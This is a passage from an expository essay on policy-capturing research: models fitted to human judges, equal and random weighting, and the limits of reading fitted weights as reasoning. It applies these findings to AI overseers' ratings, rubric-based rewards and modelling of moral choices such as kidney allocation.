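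- In a 1978 experiment by Gorman, Clover and Doherty, eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale and a psychology exam. The table lists gains of .73, .67, .29 and .01 for its four tasks, but also notes that Camerer's earlier review had put the gain at .08.
- MacGregor and Slovic had 103 students estimate how long runners would take to finish a marathon. The gains were between .16 and .24.
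- Wiggins and Kohen's Illinois students contributed a gain of .17.

These three studies, out of 35, account for about two thirds of the total gain. Without them, the average gain (weighted by the number of judges) would fall from .07 to .03, so .07 is a poor guess at the gain from a new application.

Two statistical corrections raise the estimate instead. The first is for publication bias. Kaufmann and Wittmann used trim-and-fill, which looks for lopsidedness in the results of small and large studies and adds the studies that seem to be missing. It added 12 tasks and raised the average gain to .10, the opposite of what one would expect if researchers had been hiding failures of judge modelling. However, trim-and-fill can't separate lopsidedness caused by unpublished studies from lopsidedness caused by real differences between tasks, and Kaufmann and Wittmann advise caution about it.

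The second correction makes a much bigger difference. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argue that measurement errors in the original studies make the models look less accurate than they are. If a clinic's diagnoses are unreliable, for instance, even a perfect formula will fail to match them. Their main adjustment divides the observed G by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the judgments and the outcomes. With an observed G of .60 and reliabilities of .80 and .70, the corrected G would be .60/√.56, or .80. When Kaufmann and Wittmann used corrected values for 44 of the tasks, the estimated gain rose from .07 to .23.

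That figure is probably too high. Correcting for errors in the outcomes is reasonable, since nobody wants a formula to reproduce a clinic's mistakes, but correcting G for errors in the judgments is harder to justify. As Dawes points out, random error in the variable that a regression predicts makes the weights less precise but leaves their expected proportions unchanged. With enough cases, a judge's random error should therefore hardly lower G. The correction seems to count the removal of that error twice, by raising G and by setting R_s to 1. A developer also can't deploy a corrected policy, only the one fitted to the existing ratings.

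### Experts and novices

The evidence for a gain is weakest for experts, whom AI developers will often want to model. Kaufmann and Wittmann report an average gain of .12 for novices (20 tasks, interval .03 to .20) and .03 for experts (32 tasks, interval −.07 to .10). The expert interval includes zero. Its midpoint is closer to .02 than to the reported .03, and the individual expert tasks also average .02 when weighted by the number of judges.

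The interval is probably too wide. Its width is about right for an ordinary correlation from 532 independent observations, but the gain is a difference between two accuracies on the same cases, so much of the sampling error cancels. Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer the credibility interval, which is meant to show how much the true gain varies between tasks. For experts it runs from .03 to .03, because their method treats every difference between tasks as sampling error. That is hard to believe when the results range from −.17 to .12. The results suggest that modelling experts helps in some tasks and hurts in others, with a slight gain on average.

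Karelaia and Hogarth's averages suggest where the difference between experts and novices comes from:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | .68 | .83 |
| Predictability (R_e) | .74 | .81 |
| Consistency (R_s) | .83 | .79 |
| Residual knowledge (C) | .17 | .03 |
| Gain from perfect consistency | .09 | .14 |
| Loss of residual knowledge | .06 | .01 |
| Net gain | .02 | .13 |

The last three rows are calculated by applying Goldberg's formula to the averages. The results are approximate, because a product of averages is not the average of the products, but the net gains are very close to those Kaufmann and Wittmann found in a different selection of studies. Replacing experts with models of their judgments removes less inconsistency, because experts are more consistent to begin with, and loses more knowledge.

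The table doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, though. The experts worked on less predictable tasks, and novices are the usual participants in laboratory experiments, where there is often nothing to know beyond the cues. In two studies in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, experts and novices did the same tasks, and there was little difference between them. In one, two experts and two students forecast temperature and precipitation, and the gain was zero on all four tasks. In the other, ten clinicians and five students estimated IQ from inkblot tests, and both groups beat their models, the clinicians by .14 and .17 and the students by .19. The overall difference between experts and novices also reverses after correction for measurement error, with gains of .22 for experts and .17 for novices.

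A gain of about zero would still be a good result for a developer who wants to extend an expert's supervision. Goldberg argued that a judge has to be substantially more accurate than the model to be worth the extra cost, because an expert who has supplied enough ratings to fit the model can do other work. A model that only matches the expert's accuracy could rate ten thousand reports after the expert has rated a few hundred.

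### Where the judges won

Kaufmann and Wittmann's table includes these tasks in which the judges beat their models by at least .05:

| Judges | Task | Cases | Model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 students | Estimate IQ from inkblot test results | 30 | −.19 |
| 10 clinicians | Estimate IQ from inkblot test results | 30 | −.17, −.14 |
| 16 insurance managers | Predict which sales staff will succeed | 160 to 200 | −.08 |
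| 24 psychology students | Forecast sales | 40 | −.07 |
| 6 polygraph examiners | Detect lies about a theft | 30 | −.06 |
| 40 general practitioners | Decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant | 20 | −.05 |
| 29 clinicians | Tell psychosis from neurosis | 181 | −.05 |

These tasks don't differ in any obvious way from the ones where the models did better than the judges. Most of the samples have well under 100 real cases, the number Armstrong recommends, and the inkblot study estimated ten weights from 30 cases. In another study in the same collection, ten clinicians estimated IQ from inkblot tests of 78 patients, and the models were ahead by .05. The general practitioners' result has a further weakness because the "outcome" was the opinion of an expert on prescribing guidelines.

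Some of these judges may have been following valid rules that a weighted sum can't represent, like the psychologists who looked for the highest score. A more flexible model could in principle learn such rules from enough judgments. Both meta-analyses cover only linear models, so they don't show how often a flexible model would outperform a judge who had outperformed a linear one. Economists have since fitted machine-learned models to the decisions of bail judges, with far more cases than any of these studies had. In the recent temperature experiment by Hardy and colleagues, formulas again beat the people whose judgments they were fitted to, but those people were novices.

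Models of the judges performed about as well as the judges in a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, scored nine features of each slide, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of −.01 for the models of these pathologists. Dawes explains that the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. Applying the pathologists' weights more consistently could not help, because those weights had little to do with survival. The features they had scored did predict survival when the weights came from a regression on the outcomes.

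## Does the advantage come from the judge's knowledge or only from consistency?

A captured policy takes its weights from the judge and applies them with perfect consistency, so comparing it with the judge can't show whether the weights or the consistency makes it more accurate. In 1971 Dawes thought that both did. He believed that judges follow valid principles inconsistently and that the captured policy recovers those principles. A year later he wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew the explanation.

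He changed his mind because of a comparison with formulas that were as consistent as a captured policy but whose weights did not come from any judge. Dawes and Corrigan published the full results in 1974. They put all the cues on the same scale and reversed some of them so that a higher value should always mean a higher outcome. They then drew a random number from a normal distribution for each cue, dropped any minus sign, and used the result as the weight. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of the five tasks described in the previous section. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

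| Task | Judges | Captured policies | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases | Best weighted sum (R_e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
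| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Equal weights beat the average captured policy in all five tasks. Random weights did about as well as the captured policies in the first two tasks and better in the next two. They did worse only in the ellipse task, the one task where the experimenters told people the right answer after every case. So in the four real tasks, the judges' weights were on average no better than random ones, and most of the advantage over the judge must have come from consistency.

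At least one judge did have useful weights. The best of the models fitted to the judgments of Goldberg's 29 psychologists reached .43, compared with .34 for equal weights, though nobody could have identified it without the diagnoses.

The random formulas also included some knowledge, because Dawes and Corrigan had given their weights the right signs. A captured policy can have a wrong sign, either because the judge is mistaken or because a regression on 90 cases with ten cues is imprecise.

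Equal weights were bound to beat the average random formula. If we average the predictions of all the random formulas, the differences between their weights cancel and leave an equally weighted sum. When each formula's predictions correlate positively with the outcome, the averaged prediction correlates with it more strongly than the individual predictions do on average, much as when we average the predictions of several judges.

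More surprisingly, equal weights beat weights fitted to the outcomes by regression in three tasks. Dawes explains that regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The grades studies had nine students per cue, and fewer once the researchers set some aside for testing. In the psychosis study, which had 78 patients per cue, regression easily beat equal weights. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, that equal weights can predict better when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences in importance between the cues.

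### Why the weights often matter so little

The accuracy of any weighted sum, including a captured policy, is R_e times its correlation with the best weighted sum. A formula with the wrong weights can therefore still predict well if that correlation is high.

Suppose two overseers rate reports on two cues, X and Y, each with a standard deviation of 1. One overseer uses X + 2Y and the other uses 2X + Y, so they disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the cues. If the cues correlate at r, the two scores have a covariance of 4 + 5r and each has a variance of 5 + 4r. The correlation between the scores is therefore (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r).

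| Correlation between the cues | X + 2Y with 2X + Y | Pairs of reports ranked the same way | Either overseer with X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .93 | 88% | .98 |
| 0 | .80 | 80% | .95 |
| −.5 | .50 | 67% | .87 |
| −.8 | .00 | 50% | .71 |

(The percentages assume normally distributed scores.)

When the cues are positively correlated, a report that does well on one usually does well on the other, and most choices of weights will put it near the top. But suppose X is completeness and Y is brevity. Most reports will be either long and complete or short and incomplete, and their ranking depends on how much brevity the overseer will give up for completeness. At a correlation of −.8, the two overseers' scores are uncorrelated, even though both value both qualities.

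The same algebra explains Dawes and Corrigan's result for the ellipses. All three features contributed equally to the value, so equal weights were best. If three cues are uncorrelated, randomly weighted sums of the kind they used have an average correlation of √3/2, or .87, with the equally weighted sum. Multiplying this by the R_e of .97 gives .84, the figure in their table.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, estimated how much accuracy a formula loses by using equal weights when the correct weights are known. Wainer assumed that the cues are standardised and uncorrelated, and that each correct weight is equally likely to be anywhere between .25 and .75. Using .5 for every cue then gives an average squared error of 1/48 per weight, so a formula with k cues explains on average k/48 less of the variance in outcomes than it would with the correct weights. (Wainer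 gives k/96, but the integral leaves out the probability density, which is 2 on an interval half a unit wide.) With three cues, the correct weights would explain 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights about 6 percentage points less.

Very different weights can even fit equally well. Waller's *Fungible weights in multiple regression* shows that with three or more cues, any set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite family with exactly the same fit. For example, if the cues are uncorrelated and the best weights are 1, 1 and 1, then the weights (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) all give predictions that correlate at .94 with the best ones. It is therefore risky to infer a judge's reasoning from the fitted weights.

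### When equal weights go wrong

Wainer's argument requires every cue to point in the right direction. The overseer in the three-cue example gets one direction wrong by penalising agents for admitting problems. This overseer's standardised weights were 10, −6 and 5, and the outcome model's were 10, 3 and 0, which gave a G of .62.

Giving all three cues equal weight but keeping the overseer's signs would lower G to .39, because the overseer weights evidence more heavily than the two cues that do harm, and equal weighting removes that advantage. If the developer learned that admitted problems are a good sign and that length is irrelevant, equal weights on evidence and admitted problems would give a G of .88. Weights can therefore matter a lot when a formula is far from the best one, though they matter little near it.

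Even the correct signs may not be enough. Suppose that evidence and length have a correlation of .8, and that the standardised outcome model gives evidence a weight of 1 and length a weight of −.3, because extra pages are padding once we know how much evidence a report contains. Length by itself still goes with better work, since longer reports usually contain more evidence. These are the correlations of three simple formulas with the outcome model's predictions:

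- evidence plus length: .85
- evidence minus length: .53
- evidence alone: .97

The formula with the correct signs does worst, because subtracting length at full weight removes most of what evidence contributes. Wainer warns about cues like this, whose weights stay negative after the modeller has tried to orient them properly. In this example the developer should leave length out.

### Random weights against hiring experts

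Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated Dawes and Corrigan's comparison with 847 candidates for management jobs. Between 1980 and 1999, a consulting firm's psychologists, all with doctoral training, had assessed the candidates for two companies using interviews, group discussions, tests and simulated office work. Each candidate had scores on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, which the psychologist combined by judgment into an overall rating. The outcome was the supervisor's later rating of job performance.

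Yu and Kuncel tried two kinds of random weighting, each 10,000 times. In one, they drew seven positive weights and used them for every candidate. In the other, they drew seven new weights for each candidate, which removes consistency as well as any knowledge of what matters.

| | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Experts' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
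| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Same random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Runs in which the same random weights for everyone beat the experts | 77% | 100% | 100% |

Random weighting was roughly twice as accurate when the weights stayed the same for every candidate. At Company B, the experts did about as well as formulas whose weights changed with each candidate.

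The percentages in the last row show how much accuracy depends on the choice of weights. They don't show how likely the experts would be to lose with new candidates, because all 10,000 runs used the same candidates. At Company A, the average difference was .01, which is far too small to establish with 231 people. The much larger differences at Company B are better evidence.

Changing the weights for each candidate also adds error because the weights' total changes. Yu and Kuncel drew each weight separately from between 0 and .5, so one candidate's weights might add up to 1.4 and the next candidate's to 2.1. The second candidate could then score higher with a worse profile. Human judges are unlikely to be inconsistent in quite this way, so an expert who only matches these formulas isn't necessarily changing weights at random.

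Yu and Kuncel point out other limits. Most psychologists had assessed too few candidates to be studied individually, so the results pool good and bad assessors. The differences may be larger or smaller at other firms. The psychologists may also have had information beyond the seven scores, and a rare red flag could matter greatly. Yu and Kuncel are therefore reluctant to replace judgment entirely with equal weights, and suggest options such as averaging several experts' judgments or letting experts choose the weights that a formula then applies.

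They also didn't fit captured policies to the psychologists' ratings. Their study shows that the experts combined the scores poorly, but not whether the experts' underlying weights were better than random.

### What the judge still contributes

None of these formulas could have worked without people who knew the subject. Someone had to decide that leadership was worth scoring, that more of it was better, and how much each candidate had shown. Dawes concludes that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. He compares this with chess, where grandmasters consider no more moves than other experts but know which ones to look at.

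In the Hodgkin's disease study, the pathologists' useful skill was scoring the slides. A model of their judgments would have preserved the weights they gave those scores, which did not help predict survival, and someone would still have had to score every slide.

Sometimes a cue has to be recoded before a weighted sum can use it. If the best reports are three pages long, extra length helps only up to that point and then hurts. An expert who knows this can replace length with distance from three pages, so that a smaller value is always better. Dawes argues that weighted sums work well when increasing a cue always predicts a better outcome, or always a worse one, whatever the values of the other cues, even if the true relationship isn't a straight line.

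Choosing two cues and their signs can be enough to make a useful prediction. Dawes describes a formula for marital happiness that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. In a study of 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Among 27 people at the University of Oregon, the difference correlated .40 with self-rated happiness, though neither cue alone predicted it significantly.

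This suggests that a developer may learn more from spending an hour asking overseers which features of a report they look for, and which of these are good signs, than from collecting another hundred overall ratings. The developer should also compare any captured policy with an equally weighted formula before concluding that it reflects the overseer's expertise. If there are no outcomes to check against, the developer can run both formulas on the same reports and ask the overseer to explain which is right where they disagree.

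### When there is no outcome to predict

The weights discussed so far are estimates that can be checked against outcomes. Weights can also express what someone wants. If one person values safety twice as much as speed and another values them equally, past cases can't show which of them is correct.

Hammond and Adelman dealt with this problem in Denver in the 1970s (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). The police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, arguing that the existing bullets often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support it, and the public hearings turned into arguments for or against particular bullets. Policymakers were making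 claims about ballistics, while the experts were in effect deciding how much injury was acceptable.

Hammond and Adelman separated these questions. They asked the policymakers what mattered about a bullet and arrived at three things: how well it stops someone from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these dimensions without saying which one the police should use. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet with the highest score was more effective than the old one and less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

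This bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so no weights were needed to prefer it. The weights mattered for choosing it over other good bullets. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any positive weights would have picked one of those eight. But among the eight, a more effective bullet was also a more harmful one. Stillwell and Edwards, two decision researchers, showed more generally that removing the clearly inferior options makes a choice more sensitive to the weights, because the cues conflict among the remaining options, as completeness and brevity did above.

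Equal weights were not neutral either, because the experts' ratings of injury and of danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Giving each of the three dimensions a third of the weight therefore gave about two thirds to avoiding harm and one third to stopping effectiveness. That split may have been reasonable, but it resulted from how the policymakers had divided up their concerns.

When weights express values, consistency is the only term of the lens model equation that still applies. A model fitted to an overseer's judgments can still keep the overseer's mood from affecting a decision, but random or equal weights are no longer an acceptable substitute, because the overseer was supposed to provide the weights.

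### Which kind of case is AI oversight?

An overseer's judgment usually involves both outcomes and values. Whether an agent's code works is a question about outcomes. How far an assistant should go in helping with a request that might do harm is largely a question of values, although the probability of harm is a question about outcomes. An overseer who gives one overall rating combines outcomes and values by intuition, as the two sides did in Denver.

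AI developers often split a judgment into parts with a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output, often with weights. Several recent papers compare different weights for the same criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that including the weights made little difference when training a model to answer health questions. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, found that one fixed set of weights was 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety than weights an AI judge wrote for each task.

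Other results show that weights can matter. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares equal weights with a benchmark's official importance weights and with learned weights. The official weights were worse than equal ones in four of ten settings and no different in two. The learned weights were better in nine, but they required labelled data and were prone to overfitting. In *MetaRubric* (2026), keeping both the criteria and their weights fixed during training lowered the score on a difficult health benchmark by 3.2 points. Rewriting the criteria helped more there than adjusting the weights.

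Rubrics can also fail to meet the conditions that made equal weights work so well for Dawes and Corrigan. Their cues were a few broad measures that experts thought important, but a rubric may list many minor or overlapping criteria next to an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, a wrong answer that has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than an answer that correctly says Paris.

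The weights in a rubric can also express values. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from a constitution, a document of principles for how an AI should behave, and scores responses with a weighted sum of specific behaviours. People could set these weights directly, or a developer could estimate them from people's preferences. In the paper's experiments, however, the model being trained scored the behaviours and also ranked the responses, and the weights came from those rankings. In Denver's terms, the model supplied both the ballistics and the policy, though the constitution may have guided it.

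A developer following the Denver approach would have tests and specialists score the factual criteria, and have the overseers entitled to weigh the competing values set the weights. The overseers should spend most of their time on cases where the criteria conflict, such as a very useful answer that carries some risk. If one answer is both more useful and safer than the alternative, it will score higher under almost any weights, so the developer learns little about what the overseers want from their ratings of such pairs.

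## Do the fitted weights show how the judge reasons?

Researchers often read fitted weights as if they show how the judge reasons. In *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990) write that computed models reveal how much importance doctors attach to different items of clinical and social data. In *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, Ganzach (2000) compared weights fitted to the judgments of Meehl's psychologists with weights fitted to the diagnoses, and concluded that the psychologists relied too heavily on signs of illness.

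A developer would like to read an overseer's weights in the same way. If the weights describe the overseer's reasoning, the developer can point out bad habits and predict how the overseer would react to a kind of report that nobody has rated. If they only reproduce past ratings, both uses are risky.

### Two minerals with one formula

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist who tests only for composition writes CaCO₃ for each. Optical tests show that they have different crystal structures. Aragonite can slowly turn into calcite, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Hoffman compared a formula fitted to judgments with the chemist's formula. The fitted formula explains some properties of the judge and is useful for prediction, but we don't know how completely or accurately it represents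 the underlying process.

Hoffman also gave an arithmetical example in which the formula J = X + Y predicts a judge's ratings well. When X + Y is not negative, J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) gives exactly the same predictions but takes many more steps to work out. We can't learn which formula the judge is using by collecting more ratings.

This didn't trouble Hoffman much, because by "mental process" he meant only the function that links the information to the judgment, "a set of intervening variables, nothing more." He set aside the judge's private experience, which nobody else can observe, and he thought that brain measurements might be informative one day but had revealed little so far. On his definition, a formula that predicts the judgments describes the process adequately.

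The definition is coherent, but it doesn't help a developer much. The two formulas in Hoffman's example agree on every possible case, whereas most rival models of a judge agree only roughly, and only on cases like those used to fit them. They may therefore predict different responses from the overseer to the next unusual report, and experiments can investigate which model is right without access to private experience.

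### A weight on something the judge never saw

Even a formula that predicts well for a good reason can have misleading weights. Suppose that agents attach files to their reports, some of them useful test logs and the rest padding. The number of useful logs and the number of padding files vary equally and are unrelated. The overseer ignores the padding and gives higher ratings to reports with more useful logs. But the researcher hasn't recorded the number of useful logs, and uses the total number of files and the number of padding files as cues.

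The correlations could then be the ones in an example that Hoffman took from a statistics textbook. The total correlates at .400 with the ratings, the padding at .000 with the ratings, and the two cues at .707 with each other. With two standardised cues, the regression weights are:

- total files: (.400 − .000 × .707) / (1 − .707²) = .800
- padding files: (.000 − .400 × .707) / (1 − .707²) = −.566

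The regression subtracted the padding from the total to recover the number of useful logs. Padding has no effect on this overseer, so the −.566 is not a penalty for it. Hoffman points out that a cue like this would get the same weight even if the judge never had access to it.

His remedy was to calculate relative weights. A cue's relative weight is its standardised weight multiplied by its correlation with the judgments, then divided by R², the share of variance that the formula explains (.32 here). This correctly gives padding a share of zero, but it gives the total number of files a share of 100%, even though the overseer doesn't care about the total either.

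Relative weights can also be negative. If two cues correlate at .8 and have standardised weights of 1 and −.3, their shares are about 125% and −25%, which are hard to interpret as importance.

Hoffman also considered whether a regression would give weight to a cue that the judge ignores but that is correlated with one the judge uses. Suppose a judge estimates people's intelligence from their school grades and ignores their fathers' IQs, which are correlated with the grades. As long as the regression includes the grades, the fathers' IQs will get no weight, apart from chance. But an overseer's real cue may be missing from the regression, as the useful logs were, and then the weight goes to cues correlated with it.

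### Why a good fit is weak evidence

In a 1968 comment on Hoffman's work, Bert Green distinguished between describing judgments and explaining them. The psychologist Norman Anderson objected more specifically that researchers were taking a high correlation as evidence that a judge adds up the cues, when a judge who does something else can produce one just as easily. He called this weak inference.

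Suppose an overseer scores reports from 1 to 5 for evidence and for clarity, then multiplies the two scores to get a rating. If all 25 combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum of the scores has a correlation of .95 with the ratings, which most researchers would be pleased with. But the weighted sum always adds 3 to the rating for an extra point for evidence, while the overseer adds 1 for the least clear reports and 5 for the clearest.

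Anderson had people judge every combination of cue values and plotted the results. The lines for different levels of clarity are parallel if a judge adds the cues and fan out if the judge multiplies them. Hoffman and two colleagues used a similar design with radiologists who judged whether stomach ulcers were malignant. The radiologists often interpreted one sign in the light of another, but this had a small influence on their ratings overall.

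A small influence can still be systematic. For example, Meehl's psychologists gave extra weight to a patient's highest scores. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), Ganzach found that formulas with a term for the spread among the scores fitted the psychologists' judgments better than a weighted sum did.

### Rules that stop at the first bad sign

Some researchers doubt that busy people weigh all the cues. *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement* (Dhami and Harries, 2001) reports that a regression and a simple rule called the matching heuristic fitted doctors' judgments about equally well.

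The matching heuristic checks yes-or-no cues one at a time. To model bail decisions, for example, a researcher ranks the cues by how often cases with the worrying value ended in a punitive decision. The heuristic checks the cues in that order and predicts a punitive decision at the first worrying value. If it finds none among the first few cues, it predicts a lenient decision. The data determine how many cues it checks before doing so.

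In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami applied the heuristic to bail decisions in two London courts. The heuristic predicted the decisions better than a more complex model in which the court weighs all the relevant information, as due process requires. The useful cues were the earlier decisions of the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, and Dhami concluded that the courts were "passing the buck."

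This is good evidence about which information predicted the decisions, but weaker evidence about how the magistrates reasoned. A heuristic that checks three cues in turn and refuses bail at the first bad sign makes the same decisions as a formula that counts the bad signs and refuses bail if there are any. The order of checking affects only how soon the search ends, which the decisions don't show. The prosecution and the magistrates may also both have responded to facts that the researcher had not recorded.

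Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tried to reproduce the result with 639 case files from two Israeli traffic judges. The psychologist Arndt Bröder had argued that the earlier comparison was unfair because the heuristic had one more adjustable parameter than its rival. Leiser and Schatzberg therefore tried many versions of both kinds of model, chose the best number of cues for each, and tested them on cases not used for fitting. The heuristic no longer performed best, but it came close with only a fraction of the cues, which they thought remarkable.

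### Listening to judges think

If decisions alone can't show how a judge reasons, a researcher can record what happens before the decision, an approach called process tracing. In the 1960s Benjamin Kleinmuntz had clinicians think aloud into a tape recorder while they made diagnoses, and turned what they said into a computer program. The program was a long branching sequence of tests that looked nothing like a weighted sum.

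Hillel Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Don Kleinmuntz argued in 1979 that regression and process tracing describe the same judgments at different levels of detail. Suppose an overseer approves reports by these rules:

- With eight or more supported claims, allow up to two admitted problems.
- With six or seven, allow one.
- With four or five, allow none.
- With fewer than four, reject the report.

A recording of this overseer would contain no arithmetic. But the formula "approve if E − 2P is at least 4", where E is the number of supported claims (0 to 10) and P the number of admitted problems (0 to 5), matches the overseer's decision for 65 of the 66 possible combinations. The overseer lets two more supported claims make up for one more problem. This trade-off is easier to see in the formula than in the rules, though the rules are closer to what the overseer actually does. Michael Doherty and Berndt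 Brehmer also defended Hoffman's approach in a thirty-year retrospective on his paper.

How well a weighted sum can approximate a set of rules depends on the task. Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues, in *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task*, had people classify contacts in a simulated naval air-defence task. They fitted each person's classifications with a linear model and with a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules that an algorithm learns from the data. The trees fitted the classifications better and predicted new ones more accurately. The complexity of a person's tree was significantly correlated with that person's response times, which were not used to fit it. This correlation is stronger evidence than accuracy alone that the trees resemble people's reasoning, although difficult cases could produce both slow answers and complicated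 trees.

### Do judges know their own policies?

Asking the judge how they reason may not help, as one of Hoffman's examples shows. A counselling psychologist, whom Hoffman calls D, rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire and described a rather intricate method. D said that scores near the average hardly mattered and that certain pairs of scores counted only if both were extreme.

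Hoffman built a formula to match D's description, multiplying the paired scores together and using a transformation that emphasised extreme scores. It correlated with D's ratings at .88, while an ordinary weighted sum of the scores reached .91. D had also overestimated how much the pairs mattered. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that generalising from one psychologist was perhaps reckless. The formula may also have done worse because Hoffman translated D's description badly.

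Later studies have often found that the importance people assign to cues doesn't match the fitted weights, and many psychologists concluded that judges have little insight into their own policies. Leiser and Schatzberg hoped to test this by comparing their models with the traffic judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

Reilly and Doherty found more favourable evidence in studies published in 1989 and 1992. They showed students the fitted policies of several people, with their own among them, and asked each student which was theirs. Students could often tell, even though they had done badly at stating their weights.

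The two results are compatible. Dividing 100 points among cues means putting numbers on a habit, which is hard even for people who know the habit well. The mismatch can also come from the regression, since quite different weights may fit almost equally well when cues are correlated. Picking out the right policy doesn't require complete insight. An overseer who knows only that they give evidence the most weight will succeed if every other policy in the line-up gives the most weight to something else.

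A developer could therefore show overseers several fitted formulas that differ in one doubtful respect, such as whether length counts, and ask which was fitted to their own judgments. Their answers would then be more informative about that weight.

### Who should get the kidney?

Several recent studies examine whether AI systems could make moral decisions by modelling people's judgments. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should receive an available kidney. Each participant chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained why.

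Half of them described thresholds or other nonlinear ways of using a feature. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Some gave weight to time on the waiting list only after about five years, having been told that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One looked at dependents only if the transplant would give the patients similar numbers of extra years.

When the interviewers offered five descriptions of how people decide, many participants said assigning weights to features was closest to what they did. They could say which weights were larger, but couldn't give precise numbers. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One of them had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then found that they influenced a choice.

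Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models don't accurately capture how people make moral decisions. Their interviews are good evidence that people don't describe their decisions as weighted sums, but how people describe their decisions isn't quite the same as how they make them. D's description wasn't a weighted sum either. Many participants also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

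Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) turned these descriptions into a model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. The model converts each feature into a score, using a curve that may contain steps or flatten out, then adds the scores and compares the totals for the two patients. One feature can also change how the model scores the others. The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 55 people who had made kidney choices in two earlier studies.

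In both studies, the new model correctly predicted 90% of the choices left out of the fitting. Logistic regression, the standard weighted-sum model for choices between two options, correctly predicted 90% in the first study and 89% in the second. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one model's account of how these people reason to the other's.

To test whether the model could recover a rule, Cousins and colleagues simulated judges whose rules they knew. One simulated judge gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who had waited more than six years. The judge then compared the totals, with some random error. After training on 700 of this judge's choices, the new model predicted 76% of the rest and logistic regression 74%. The difference is tiny, but the new model's curves rose in the right places, at the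 first dependent and after six years, which the regression's straight lines could not do.

So the model can find steps where they exist. With real people, nobody knows the true rule to compare its results against. Cousins and colleagues describe one participant's apparent thresholds in detail, but for that person the new model was only 2 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression (78% against 76%), and its accuracy varied by more than 2 points depending on which choices they held out for testing.

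A person may also not have one fixed rule. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session. Participants nearly always gave the same answer when one patient was the obvious choice. On the three controversial pairs, the 52 people in the larger study departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time.

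The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models agreed about all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same with a simulated judge who followed a fixed rule without error. These are the average results for the more flexible type of model they used:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
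| Different people, all sessions | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

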